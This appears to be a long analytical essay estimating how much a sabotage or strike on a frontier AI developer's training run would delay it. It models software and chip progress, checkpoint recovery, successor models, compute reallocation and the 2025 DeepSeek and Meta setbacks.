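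Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, tries to estimate the size of that error. Davidson asks whether AI systems could improve themselves rapidly while the supply of chips stays almost fixed, which raises the same problem as repeating a run on the same cluster. In a made-up example, a company uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train its 2025 model and 3 × 10²⁵ to train its 2026 model. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so it records a gain of about 3×. To remove the effect of scale, the company should instead train a model with the 2026 methods and 10²⁵ FLOP, then estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. Davidson supposes they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gain of 2.5×.

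With those numbers, the delay in the January example rises from 3.5 months to 3.8, or by about ten days. The error is small because the company's compute grew only threefold between the two measurements. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress roughly this way, every few months, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question. Until they do, the argument is plausible but untested. The error could be larger in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers a decade in which compute grew enormously.

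The best evidence that progress continues without larger runs comes from Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in December 2026 that a large part of recent improvement came from better algorithms, which let models reach higher capability with the same compute or less (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, 2026). Epoch AI had also noted that capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little. Neither source gives a rate, but either observation would be hard to explain if methods improved by less than 1.2× a year at a fixed scale.

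For a leader repeating a run at the same size, improvement of 3× to 6× a year seems the most reasonable range, which implies a delay of about two and a half to three and a half months. This range is below the 10× guess because gains depend on scale, and above the 2.1× from the experiments because of progress in post-training. A leader about to adopt something as important as reasoning could still do much better.

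### What newer chips add

Better hardware shortens the delays less than better software does, even on favorable assumptions. The long-run trend in chip price-performance is 1.35× a year, and the more recent estimate is 1.49×. If the developer could spend its whole budget again on July's chips, every delay in the table would shrink by 14% at the first rate and 18% at the second. With software progress of 60× a year, the reduction is only three or four days.

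Few developers could do this at short notice, and the chips they could buy would depend on when they bought them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 20% more powerful than the average in the previous quarter.

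Access also varies by country. According to the same page, Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Chinese developer limited to domestic chips would have to replace a destroyed cluster from a much smaller supply, so a price-performance trend based on chips sold worldwide is a poor guide to what it could install by July.

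The largest American developers are adding computing power quickly and could move some of it to a second run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing by about 3× a year. But much of this capacity serves customers, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists a May 2026 analysis in which demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Developers would probably have to take chips for a second run from paying customers or from research.

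### How long runs last

The formula allows a recovery of months only if the original run lasted months, and the evidence on run length is mixed. Epoch AI found that training times grow by 1.4× a year (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×), based on 38 language models released since 2020 that were each among the five largest by compute at release. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI's central projection is that run lengths will reach the limit of about nine months in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. On that central projection, the largest runs would already last more than seven months.

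Anthropic's figures suggest that many important runs could be far shorter. The company said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that this total includes reinforcement learning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each delivering 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, performs 10²⁰ operations per second and would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a million seconds, or about 12 days. The January run, at nearly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would take less than six days.

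Those chips are fast and used efficiently. The common Nvidia chip from the January example delivers about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and 100,000 of them would need 39 days for the same job. Anthropic has not said how many chips it used or how long its runs took. A developer that used only 10,000 of the faster chips for the job, keeping the rest for customers and experiments, would need almost four months.

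For a run of 12 days, progress hardly affects the delay. Suppose an attack destroys the run after eight days, leaves no usable checkpoint, and keeps the developer from training for two months, as in the January example. The setback is 69 days. With progress of 3× a year, the second run takes 9.4 days instead of 11.6, and the developer finishes 67 days late. At 60× a year, the second run takes 5.3 days, and the delay is 63 days. Across the disputed range of software progress, the delay therefore varies by four days, compared with almost three months for a six-month run.

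Nearly all of the remaining delay is downtime. If the developer could restart on the day of the attack, it would finish about eight days late at an improvement rate of 3× a year. An attacker that wants to delay a short run by months therefore has to cause months of downtime, because a short run never has much work to destroy.

But Anthropic's statement may not describe the runs that matter most to a rival. It covers only most of the year's Claude models, and IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, which would need more compute for similar results. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov says that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. On the same 100,000 fast chips, that run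 would take almost six months, as long as the one in the January example. A bigger cluster would shorten it, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

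## What an attack leaves behind

The developer in the January example has no usable checkpoint, waits two months for its cluster and then repeats the same run. Most attacks would leave a large developer with more than that. It may have a copy of the partly trained model in another building, and it will usually still have its older models, code, data, experimental results, staff and other clusters. The effective delay depends on the fastest remaining route to the target, which is often not a repeat of the lost run.

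### Resuming or restarting

Suppose the developer saved a checkpoint off-site just before the attack on 1 May, with two months of work left, and the cluster is working again on 1 July. If the developer resumes from the checkpoint, it finishes eight months after the original start, or two months late. If it restarts with July's chips and methods, it finishes after nine months, or three months late. Resuming is faster, so a fresh checkpoint limits the delay to the downtime.

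An older checkpoint leaves more work to do, and at some point starting again is faster. On unchanged chips, a resumed run lasts f · L₀, where f is the fraction of the work that remains. A restarted run lasts L₀ · exp(−gr), where g now counts only software progress. The developer should restart only if

exp(−gr) < f

In the example, f is 0.33. With software progress of 3× a year, exp(−gr) is 0.58, so resuming is clearly better than restarting. Restarting on 1 July would be better than resuming from a checkpoint saved on the day of the attack only if methods improved by more than 9× a year. The table shows how recent a checkpoint has to be at other rates.

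| Software progress per year | Length of restarted run | Resume if the checkpoint dates from after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 4.1 months | month 1.9 |
| 3× | 3.5 months | month 2.5 |
| 6× | 2.4 months | month 3.6 |
| 10× | 1.9 months | month 4.1 |

If progress runs at 3× to 6× a year, the most reasonable range for a leader, any checkpoint from the last two weeks before the attack is worth resuming from. At 10× a year, resuming from even the newest one takes about three days longer than starting over.

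Long repairs also favor restarting over resuming. If a third of the work remains and methods improve by 3× a year, restarting is faster only if the cluster comes back more than a year after the original start. Newer chips don't change the choice, because they speed up both runs by the same factor. This comparison slightly understates the case for resuming, because it assumes that the resumed run keeps January's methods. OpenAI's "surgery" on its Dota 2 system showed that developers can sometimes add new methods to a partly trained network.

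An attack late in development may leave a particularly useful checkpoint. If the attack comes during reinforcement learning, a developer with a copy of the finished pretrained model has to repeat only the reinforcement learning.

### Older models, data and know-how

A developer that loses its checkpoint still has most of the research results it paid for. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. An attack on a final run destroys none of those results unless it also reaches the records of them.

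An attacked developer is better placed than any follower because it has the complete recipe and knows how it was performing up to the day of the attack. Kaplan notes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so four months of loss measurements should help the developer decide whether the run is worth repeating.

Some examples of copying suggest what a developer can do with knowledge alone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's version, R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and guesses that o1 took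 ten times as much. A developer that lost its code but kept its staff would probably need less time than these outsiders did, because the staff would be rewriting something they had already built.

Training data may be harder to replace. Developers now buy large numbers of reinforcement learning tasks, each with a way to check the model's work. According to 许 in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese news article about a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, a single high-quality software engineering task can cost more than $10,000, and the leading laboratories will spend over $10 billion on data this year. But copies are cheap to keep, so only a careless developer would lose all of its data.

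A developer can also start from an older model. In its guess for o1, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built the model by further training GPT-4o, which it already had. If so, a developer whose pretraining run is destroyed might reach part of its target by doing more reinforcement learning on its previous model. This would work better for mathematics or programming than for abilities that depend on broad knowledge.

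The developer can also train on the outputs of a stronger model, if a competitor has released one. Epoch AI reviews several cases and guesses, without much confidence, that this can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold. Only about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) are needed to pass on much of R1's ability. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 94% on competition mathematics problems, against R1's 97%, and 62% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72%. The smallest model trained this way, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 34% on the science questions.

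In the January example, suppose a competitor releases a model with the target capability on 1 August, and training on its outputs cuts the compute needed by a factor of three. A developer that waits for this model and restarts on its old chips trains for about one month and finishes just over two months late, which is almost as good as resuming from a fresh checkpoint. But Epoch AI warns that a model trained this way usually still needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well across many kinds of task.

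### The next planned run

A large developer usually has another model planned, which limits how much any single loss can matter. If an undamaged successor will pass the same capability four months after the lost run was due, the effective delay is at most four months, however long it would take to repeat the lost run. These are the options in the January example, with software progress of 3× a year:

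| Route | Reaches the target | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|
| Resume from a fresh checkpoint | Month 8 | 2 months |
| Restart with newer chips and methods | Month 9 | 3 months |
| Restart on the same chips | Month 9.5 | 3.5 months |
| Wait for the successor | Month 10 | 4 months |

The limit matters most when repairs are slow. A developer that could not restart until a year after its first attempt would finish 7.5 months late if it had to repeat the run, but four months late if a successor was training safely on another cluster.

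Repeating the lost run can also be a bad idea. Suppose the only chips available for a restart are those reserved for the successor. A developer that repeats the run first reaches the old target two weeks sooner than one that goes straight to the successor, but starts the successor three and a half months late. Most developers would skip the lost model and accept the two-week delay.

A gap of a few months between models is realistic, since Anthropic released several Claude models in 2026. Successors also tend to be larger, because the leading developers are adding compute quickly. If the lost run was due to take six months, a successor with three times the compute, also lasting six months, would do as much training in its first two months as the whole lost run. The developer could then stop early and move on to reinforcement learning, although a large model given only a third of its training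 would probably be somewhat weaker than a smaller, fully trained one.

The limit holds only if the successor is undamaged. The attack also delays a successor that was waiting for the same cluster or that needed training data written by the lost model. A successor can also turn out badly, as happened at Meta.

### Chips from elsewhere

A developer with a second cluster may not have to wait for repairs. If the January developer resumes from its checkpoint on other chips two weeks after the attack, it finishes two weeks late instead of two months. Without a checkpoint, a developer that restarts elsewhere on 1 May is delayed by 2.2 months, compared with 3.5 months for one that waits until July for the same chips. An estimate of the delay to a large developer should therefore start with how many of its chips the attack missed and how quickly it could put them to work.

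According to Denain and Wu, final training runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. To repeat a year's final runs over the following year, OpenAI would have to divert about 11% of its other R&D compute, Z.ai 14% and MiniMax 29%. Repeating them in three months would take four times that share, or about 42% for OpenAI. MiniMax could not do it even if it stopped every experiment.

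Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending, and that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Spending is the more useful measure for reallocation because it roughly tracks the chip time a developer can move. A chip moved from experiments to a training run will also do more arithmetic per hour. A bigger problem is that many experiments are small and may run on scattered machines, while a large run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them.

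A lost training run can be a small part of a company's compute spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with most of it going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the whole January run would cost about $65 million to $130 million, or roughly 1% of that bill. Anthropic could repeat such a run without much disruption.

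A run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size one commenter expects for Anthropic's next large pretraining run, would cost $2 billion to $4 billion at the same prices, or roughly a quarter to a half of the half-year bill. Newer chips would lower the cost, but the company would still have to take a large share of its chips from other work.

Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, research carried out by AI systems used about 12% of its R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If those shares held for the half-year, the 12% alone was worth more than $500 million, enough for at least four January runs. The two shares combined would not be enough for a run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same period, so Anthropic would have to cut its other experiments and training, or take chips from customers.

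A developer that needed extra compute after an attack would probably take it from customers first. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, an unofficial summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, quotes him as saying that the company keeps a minimum level of compute for model development even if this makes it harder to serve customers. Serving customers less well reduces revenue and goodwill but doesn't take compute from research.

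Taking chips from experiments delays later models by slowing software progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times R&D compute to the power 0.45. In this model, taking a fifth of the research chips slows software progress by about 10% for as long as they are gone. Barnett (2025), however, estimates the compute behind 36 pretraining innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* and concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. But the compute required for the more demanding innovations doubles every year, so losing research chips may be becoming more harmful.

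Contracts can also delay recovery. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some developers mainly use capacity rented from cloud companies, and what a tenant can move depends on its lease. Some developers also rent out their own chips. 许 reports that Elon Musk rents chips in the Colossus data centers to Anthropic under a contract that lets him take them back within 90 days, while Google signed long leases for its TPU chips without such a clause. After an attack, Musk's company could recover its chips in about three months, which is longer than the repairs took in the January example. Google would have to negotiate or wait for its leases to end.

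Plenty of chips exist outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. The January run needs 10,000, or 0.05% of them. A developer with money could probably find that many, although it would pay more in a shortage, and a government could gather more by pooling its country's chips. Far fewer places could host a run that needed a million chips.

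### Large runs that failed without an attack

Developers sometimes lose or abandon large runs for ordinary reasons, and these cases give some idea of how long recovery takes. Two of the best known are from 2025. Accounts of both rely largely on newspaper reports with unnamed sources, and the delays are hard to measure because neither company had publicly committed to a date.

The Chinese company DeepSeek planned to launch its R2 model in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, Chinese regulators had encouraged the company to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's release that January. DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on the Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on-site. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports complaints about the chips' stability, the speed of the connections between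 them and Huawei's software.

DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. In a Financial Times report quoted by OODA Loop, a person with knowledge of the launch called the training problems the main reason R2 missed its May date. R2 had still not appeared by mid-August, making it at least two and a half months late. By September DeepSeek had a newer model, the one in the forecasts of catch-up progress. If that model matched what R2 was meant to do, the delay was about four months, but an outsider can't tell without knowing R2's target.

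DeepSeek was in a similar position to an attacked developer with a second cluster. It still had its staff, code and data, and it could train on chips it knew well. But some of its delay may be time it spent trying to make the Ascend chips work before it chose to give up on them. A developer whose cluster had just been destroyed would have less reason to wait before switching.

Meta's Behemoth took much longer to replace. Capital Brief reports that Meta had intended to release this very large model in April 2025, in time for its first AI developer conference. Meta postponed the release to June and then, according to Fortune (2025), to "fall or later", because engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Analytics India Magazine, citing the New York Times, reports that Meta finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. After Meta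 announced a new superintelligence laboratory that summer, the teams working on Behemoth stopped testing it.

Meta then started on a different model instead of repairing Behemoth. SemiAnalysis describes the company rebuilding both its computing capacity and its staff. Epoch AI wrote on 7 April 2026 that Meta's next-generation model, code-named Avocado, was still to come, a year after Behemoth's original launch date. The abandoned run was not a complete waste, because Behemoth also served as a teacher for other models (Crouse, 2025, *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*). A developer that loses a model after using it this way still has the models it taught.

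That year does not measure the effective delay from losing a good run. Meta apparently dropped Behemoth because the model was not worth finishing or releasing, so it had little reason to regain the same capability quickly. It spent part of the year hiring people and building clusters for something better, and smaller models may have matched Behemoth long before Avocado was ready. A rival would be more likely to attack a run that was going well, and the developer would then have a recipe it trusted and a strong reason to repeat it quickly. But Meta kept its chips, data and money throughout, and its next large model still took more than a year. A four-month limit based on a successor's planned date could therefore be much too optimistic if the successor runs into trouble.

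## When the attack also slows research

In most of the estimates so far, training methods keep improving at their usual rate while the cluster is down. That is reasonable if the attack hits only the final run and the researchers keep their own chips, but less so if they lose the machines they use for experiments or have to hand them over for the second run. Losing chips could also slow the growing share of research that AI models now do, because the models need chips to run.

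### Progress from outside and progress from within

At one extreme, the attack does not slow research at all, because better methods keep coming at the same rate from other laboratories or from parts of the company that the attack missed. The January developer restarts on 1 July with six months of improvements. With unchanged chips and software progress of 3× a year, it finishes 3.5 months late.

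At the opposite extreme, the rate of progress depends only on how far the project has already come. Let x be the project's level and f(x) its speed at that level:

dx/dt = f(x)

The time needed to get from a lower level x₀ to a higher level x₁ is then

∫ dx / f(x), taken from x₀ to x₁

This integral does not depend on the calendar date. If the project first took four months to get from x₀ to x₁, and an attack sets it back to x₀, it needs the same four months to return to x₁, plus any downtime. From then on it follows its original path a fixed number of months late. This is true even if progress is accelerating, because the attacked project speeds up at the same levels as before. The effective delay therefore equals the full project setback.

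A real attack rarely does this, because x combines several things, and an attack can damage one without damaging the others. Sabotage of a run destroys weights, and a strike on a data center destroys chips, but the staff still know which experiments worked. The January developer keeps the improvements it made from January to April, even if nobody outside the company contributes anything. The attack threatens only the improvements due in May and June, while the cluster is down.

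The table shows the effective delay in months, on unchanged chips, for three rates of software progress.

| Research in May and June | 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues as before | 3.5 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Runs six times slower | 4.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Stops | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Stops, and the developer also loses its methods from January to April | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Even a complete two-month halt to research adds only three to four weeks to this run's delay. The halt could matter more for later models, since everything the researchers would have discovered after 1 May could arrive up to two months late.

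AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* draws a similar contrast for a policy that temporarily stops laboratories from doing larger training runs. An overhang here is how much the leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems if allowed to. In one simplified model, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the pause, and a laboratory catches up with it afterward. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a year's pause leaves capabilities a year behind where they would have been. The essay places the truth between the two but doesn't estimate where.

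The paper does give reasons to doubt that a laboratory would fully catch up. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better models also lead to further progress by speeding up research, earning revenue that pays for chips, attracting staff and generating useful data, so a laboratory that stops scaling loses some of these benefits.

Sabotage can set a team back less than a pause in some ways and more in others. A team that loses its run after four months has already learned much of what it could from the run, unlike a team that never started. Its competitors also keep working, so it can use more outside progress than it could during a pause that applied to everyone. But those competitors can also take its customers while it has no new model to sell, and sabotage may damage chips that a pause would leave intact.

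### How much discovery depends on compute

If researchers could find better algorithms on a handful of chips, almost any attack would leave research intact. Barnett's study of 36 pretraining innovations suggests that many discoveries need little compute. Barnett totaled the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced each innovation. The original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs, roughly a millionth of the compute in the January run. Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount because they were faster ways to do mathematically equivalent work, and researchers could test them without training whole models. Limiting researchers to eight Nvidia H100 chips, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

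The study probably understates how much computing power a working laboratory needs for research. It counts published experiments but not failed ones or later work to check that an idea still helps in large models. It also leaves out post-training and covers only innovations used in two open model series, so it misses what the leading American companies keep to themselves. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would probably run smaller experiments and abandon bad ones sooner.

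The hardware needed to develop a typical innovation is roughly doubling every year. If the trend continues to 2028, it will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A company with 10,000 H100s that lost 90% of them that year would have only enough left for one typical project at a time.

Researchers describe compute as scarcer than Barnett's figures suggest. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They considered a company in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast, which is 900 times as much labor, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. They guessed, with a lot of uncertainty,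 that progress would be 2 to 20 times faster.

That is a small gain from 900 times the labor. If labor contributes to progress as a power law, the answers imply an exponent of 0.10 to 0.44. Tadepalli's exponent for labor is higher, at 0.55, which makes research somewhat less dependent on chips. The interviews can't show which is right, because they covered only five people, recruited through the interviewers' own contacts, who were estimating the pace of all AI progress, not just software.

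The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because Barnett measures what it takes to find one idea, while a large laboratory tests many at once. With a tenth of its chips, the laboratory could still make many of the same discoveries, but more slowly, and it would probably also make different ones. The interviewed researchers said that small experiments are limited mostly by the time it takes to code them, and that fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, depends more on talent than on compute. But some methods fail in small models and work in large ones. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, works with GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2. A developer limited to small experiments could therefore miss some of the improvements that would most help a large second run.

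An attack that slows research should hurt a follower less, since more of its progress comes from outside. If so, followers should use less of their compute on experiments and more on final runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax's spending fits this pattern but Z.ai's does not. The comparison covers only three companies, and Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive.

### Losing nine-tenths of the compute

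An analysis published in July 2026 considers a company that loses far more than one cluster. Its R&D compute falls tenfold, with proportional cuts to experiments, AI systems that do research, and final training runs. The analysis estimates that AI progress would then be about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

The underlying model treats training as one continuous process. T is the amount of training computation the company performs per year, and S is the efficiency of its software, or how much effective compute it gets from each operation. The capability of its best model depends on E, the effective compute accumulated so far:

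dE/dt = T · S

In the July model, compute is a flow that builds up a stock of capability, and a new algorithm improves only the computation that comes after it. Several older models of AI progress multiply all the training compute ever used by the current efficiency of software, which works badly for a sudden loss of chips. If the modeler divides the total by ten, the company's best model instantly becomes much worse, as though the company had also lost its weights. If the modeler leaves the total alone, the model treats each new algorithm as improving computation the company did years ago, and the cut in chips slows progress by only about half or less.

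The same accounting can describe a destroyed training run. The attack reduces E but does not affect S, and the developer rebuilds E with better software than before. For the January run on unchanged chips, with software improving 3× a year, the delay is about 3.9 months. This is longer than the usual 3.5 months because the undisturbed run would also have used each improvement as it appeared.

For a cut in compute, the quantity of interest is the pace of progress, p, the proportional growth of E:

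p = T · S / E

If the company's training capacity stays constant after the cut, only S and E change, and the pace follows

dp/dt = p · (s − p)

where s is the growth rate of software efficiency. If software is growing faster than capability, the pace rises, and if it is growing more slowly, the pace falls. Over time p approaches s.

The research equation determines s. Leaving out a constant,

s = R / Sᵇ

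R is research effort, and the denominator represents ideas getting harder to find as software improves. The larger b is, the faster ideas get harder to find. R scales with compute raised to the power a, so a tenfold cut in compute divides R by 10ᵃ.

Immediately after the cut, the pace falls to a tenth of its previous level, because T has fallen to a tenth and S and E have not changed. Software growth falls by less if a is below 1. The pace then climbs until it matches software growth, at which point S = s · E / T.

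To find the lasting slowdown, compare a company that suffered the cut with one that didn't, at the moment each reaches the same capability, E. Call the slowdown N, so that software at the damaged company grows N times more slowly. Since it also has a tenth of the training capacity, the last equation means that its software must be 10/N times as efficient as the other company's. It needs better software to reach the same capability with fewer chips, and has therefore already used up more of the easy ideas. Its research is slower both because it has less compute and because the remaining ideas are harder:

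N = 10ᵃ · (10/N)ᵇ

Collecting the powers of N gives

N = 10^((a + b)/(1 + b))

The formula gives the two limits described in the July analysis. If b is close to zero, good ideas stay easy to find, and the slowdown equals the fall in research effort, 10ᵃ. If b is very large, software hardly improves whatever the company does, and the slowdown is the full factor of ten. As an illustration, a = 0.6 and b = 0.8 give a slowdown of 10 to the power 0.78, or about 6, though other pairs give the same answer. Replacing a with Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 for compute, and keeping the same b, gives about 5.

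The published figure of six comes from simulations. The analyst took the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, changed it to treat compute as a flow, and drew its parameters from a range of plausible values. With the parameters at their central estimates, the slowdown stayed between 5.2 and about 6 regardless of the capability level at which the cut came. A cut two years before AI could fully automate coding gave a median slowdown of about 5. Most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about the current rate of software progress. The other important input, how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute, came from a poll of AI researchers, so the simulation isn't independent confirmation of what researchers say about compute.

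For smaller losses, the factor by which the company's compute falls replaces the ten in the formula. With the illustrative values, losing half the compute slows progress by a factor of 1.7, and losing a fifth slows it by a factor of 1.2. A developer missing a fifth of its chips therefore loses about five days of progress a month. Destroying one cluster at a large company would have an effect closer to this than to a tenfold loss, since final training runs tend to use only a minority of R&D compute. A tenfold loss would require attacks on most of a company's sites.

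The long-run figure also understates the slowdown during a short shortage, because the pace of progress takes years to recover from its initial tenfold drop. With the same illustrative values, if software was improving tenfold a year before the cut, roughly the rate assumed in the July analysis, progress is about nine times slower over the first six months and about eight times slower over the first two years. This difference hardly changes the length of the delay, since the company loses 25 days of every month when progress is six times slower and 27 when it is nine times slower. Even at the low end of the published interval, it loses about three weeks of each month. The delay is therefore nearly as long as the shortage, and depends mainly on how long the victim takes to replace its chips.

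Two of the model's assumptions make six an underestimate for an attack. First, the model compares the damaged company with one whose compute and labor are frozen, but a real company that escaped attack would keep adding chips. In one run of the AI Futures Model with a single forecaster's parameters, stopping the growth of compute at the start of 2027 delayed automated coding from 2030 to 2039. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which, if compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. The paper's evidence for this theory is fairly thin, though, and comes from how capability rises with training compute in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families.

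Second, the company in the July model never has to restart training from scratch. A developer that lost its weights along with its chips would have to rebuild E at a tenth of the old rate. The January run contains six months of training, which would take 3.5 months to repeat with July's methods and all the original chips. With a tenth of the chips, it would take almost three years without further progress in software. The developer would improve its older models instead.

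The estimate is too high because it assumes the company keeps dividing its compute in the same proportions after the attack. A real company could protect whichever use mattered most. For example, it could stop training for a few months and give every remaining chip to researchers, or it could reassign chips that serve customers.

### When AI systems do the research

AI models now do enough AI research that losing them would slow it. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3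 times. Growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and they guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the evidence that persuaded METR remains redacted.

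If the pace of progress has doubled, Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that individual researchers must have sped up about 10 times. Software is only one source of capability, so doubling the overall pace requires software progress to run perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

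That estimate is disputed. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that an earlier model was even as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. Tadepalli accepts that research accelerated but argues that a company with more productive researchers would also buy more R&D compute. Counting that compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

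How much an attack slows research depends on how much of the developer's speedup came from AI and how much from compute. Suppose a developer's pace has doubled and an attack removes only its AI assistance, but all of it. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace falls from 2 to 1.2 times the old rate, a loss of 40%. If AI caused less than half, the loss is under 25%, and more of the gain depends on the chips used for experiments.

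For the January run, having this help affects the delay more than losing it for two months. If the pace of software progress has doubled, from 3× to 9× a year, the delay on unchanged chips falls from 3.5 months to 2.0. Losing 40% of that pace in May and June raises the delay only to 2.3 months. These figures assume that METR's finding carries over to training efficiency, which is uncertain because the finding rests mostly on benchmark scores.

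An attack on data centers slows research more when AI does some of the work, because the lost chips ran both researchers and experiments. A company whose researchers are all human keeps its whole workforce, so in Tadepalli's formula its rate of progress falls only with compute to the power 0.45. If AI did all the research and the number of AI researchers shrank in proportion to the chips, the exponent would rise to 1, and a tenfold loss of compute would slow progress tenfold. That is an upper limit, because the company could cut experiments to keep its AI researchers running. At Anthropic, AI researchers used only about 12% of R&D compute. AI labor matters less in the July analysis, because its model already has so much of it that experiment chips are the constraint. Research in that model still depends heavily on chips.

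Evidence from inside Anthropic that could narrow this down isn't public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR as finding no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Even a clear answer would only partly apply to an attack, because a company whose compute is growing quickly may have enough chips now but too few if it loses half of them.

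The developer's surviving finished models, including any strong ones it keeps for internal use, can also help it recover by writing code, looking for the cause of a failure and checking restored data. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

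Those multiples would not carry over to a real second run, because a developer has normally already optimized its main training code. Still, if surviving models made the second January run 20% faster, the developer would finish about two and a half weeks sooner. The models could also shorten downtime caused by damaged software. If the developer restarted on 1 June instead of 1 July, with improvement at 3× a year, its delay would fall from 3.5 months to 2.8. AI models can do much less about destroyed buildings, power equipment or chips.

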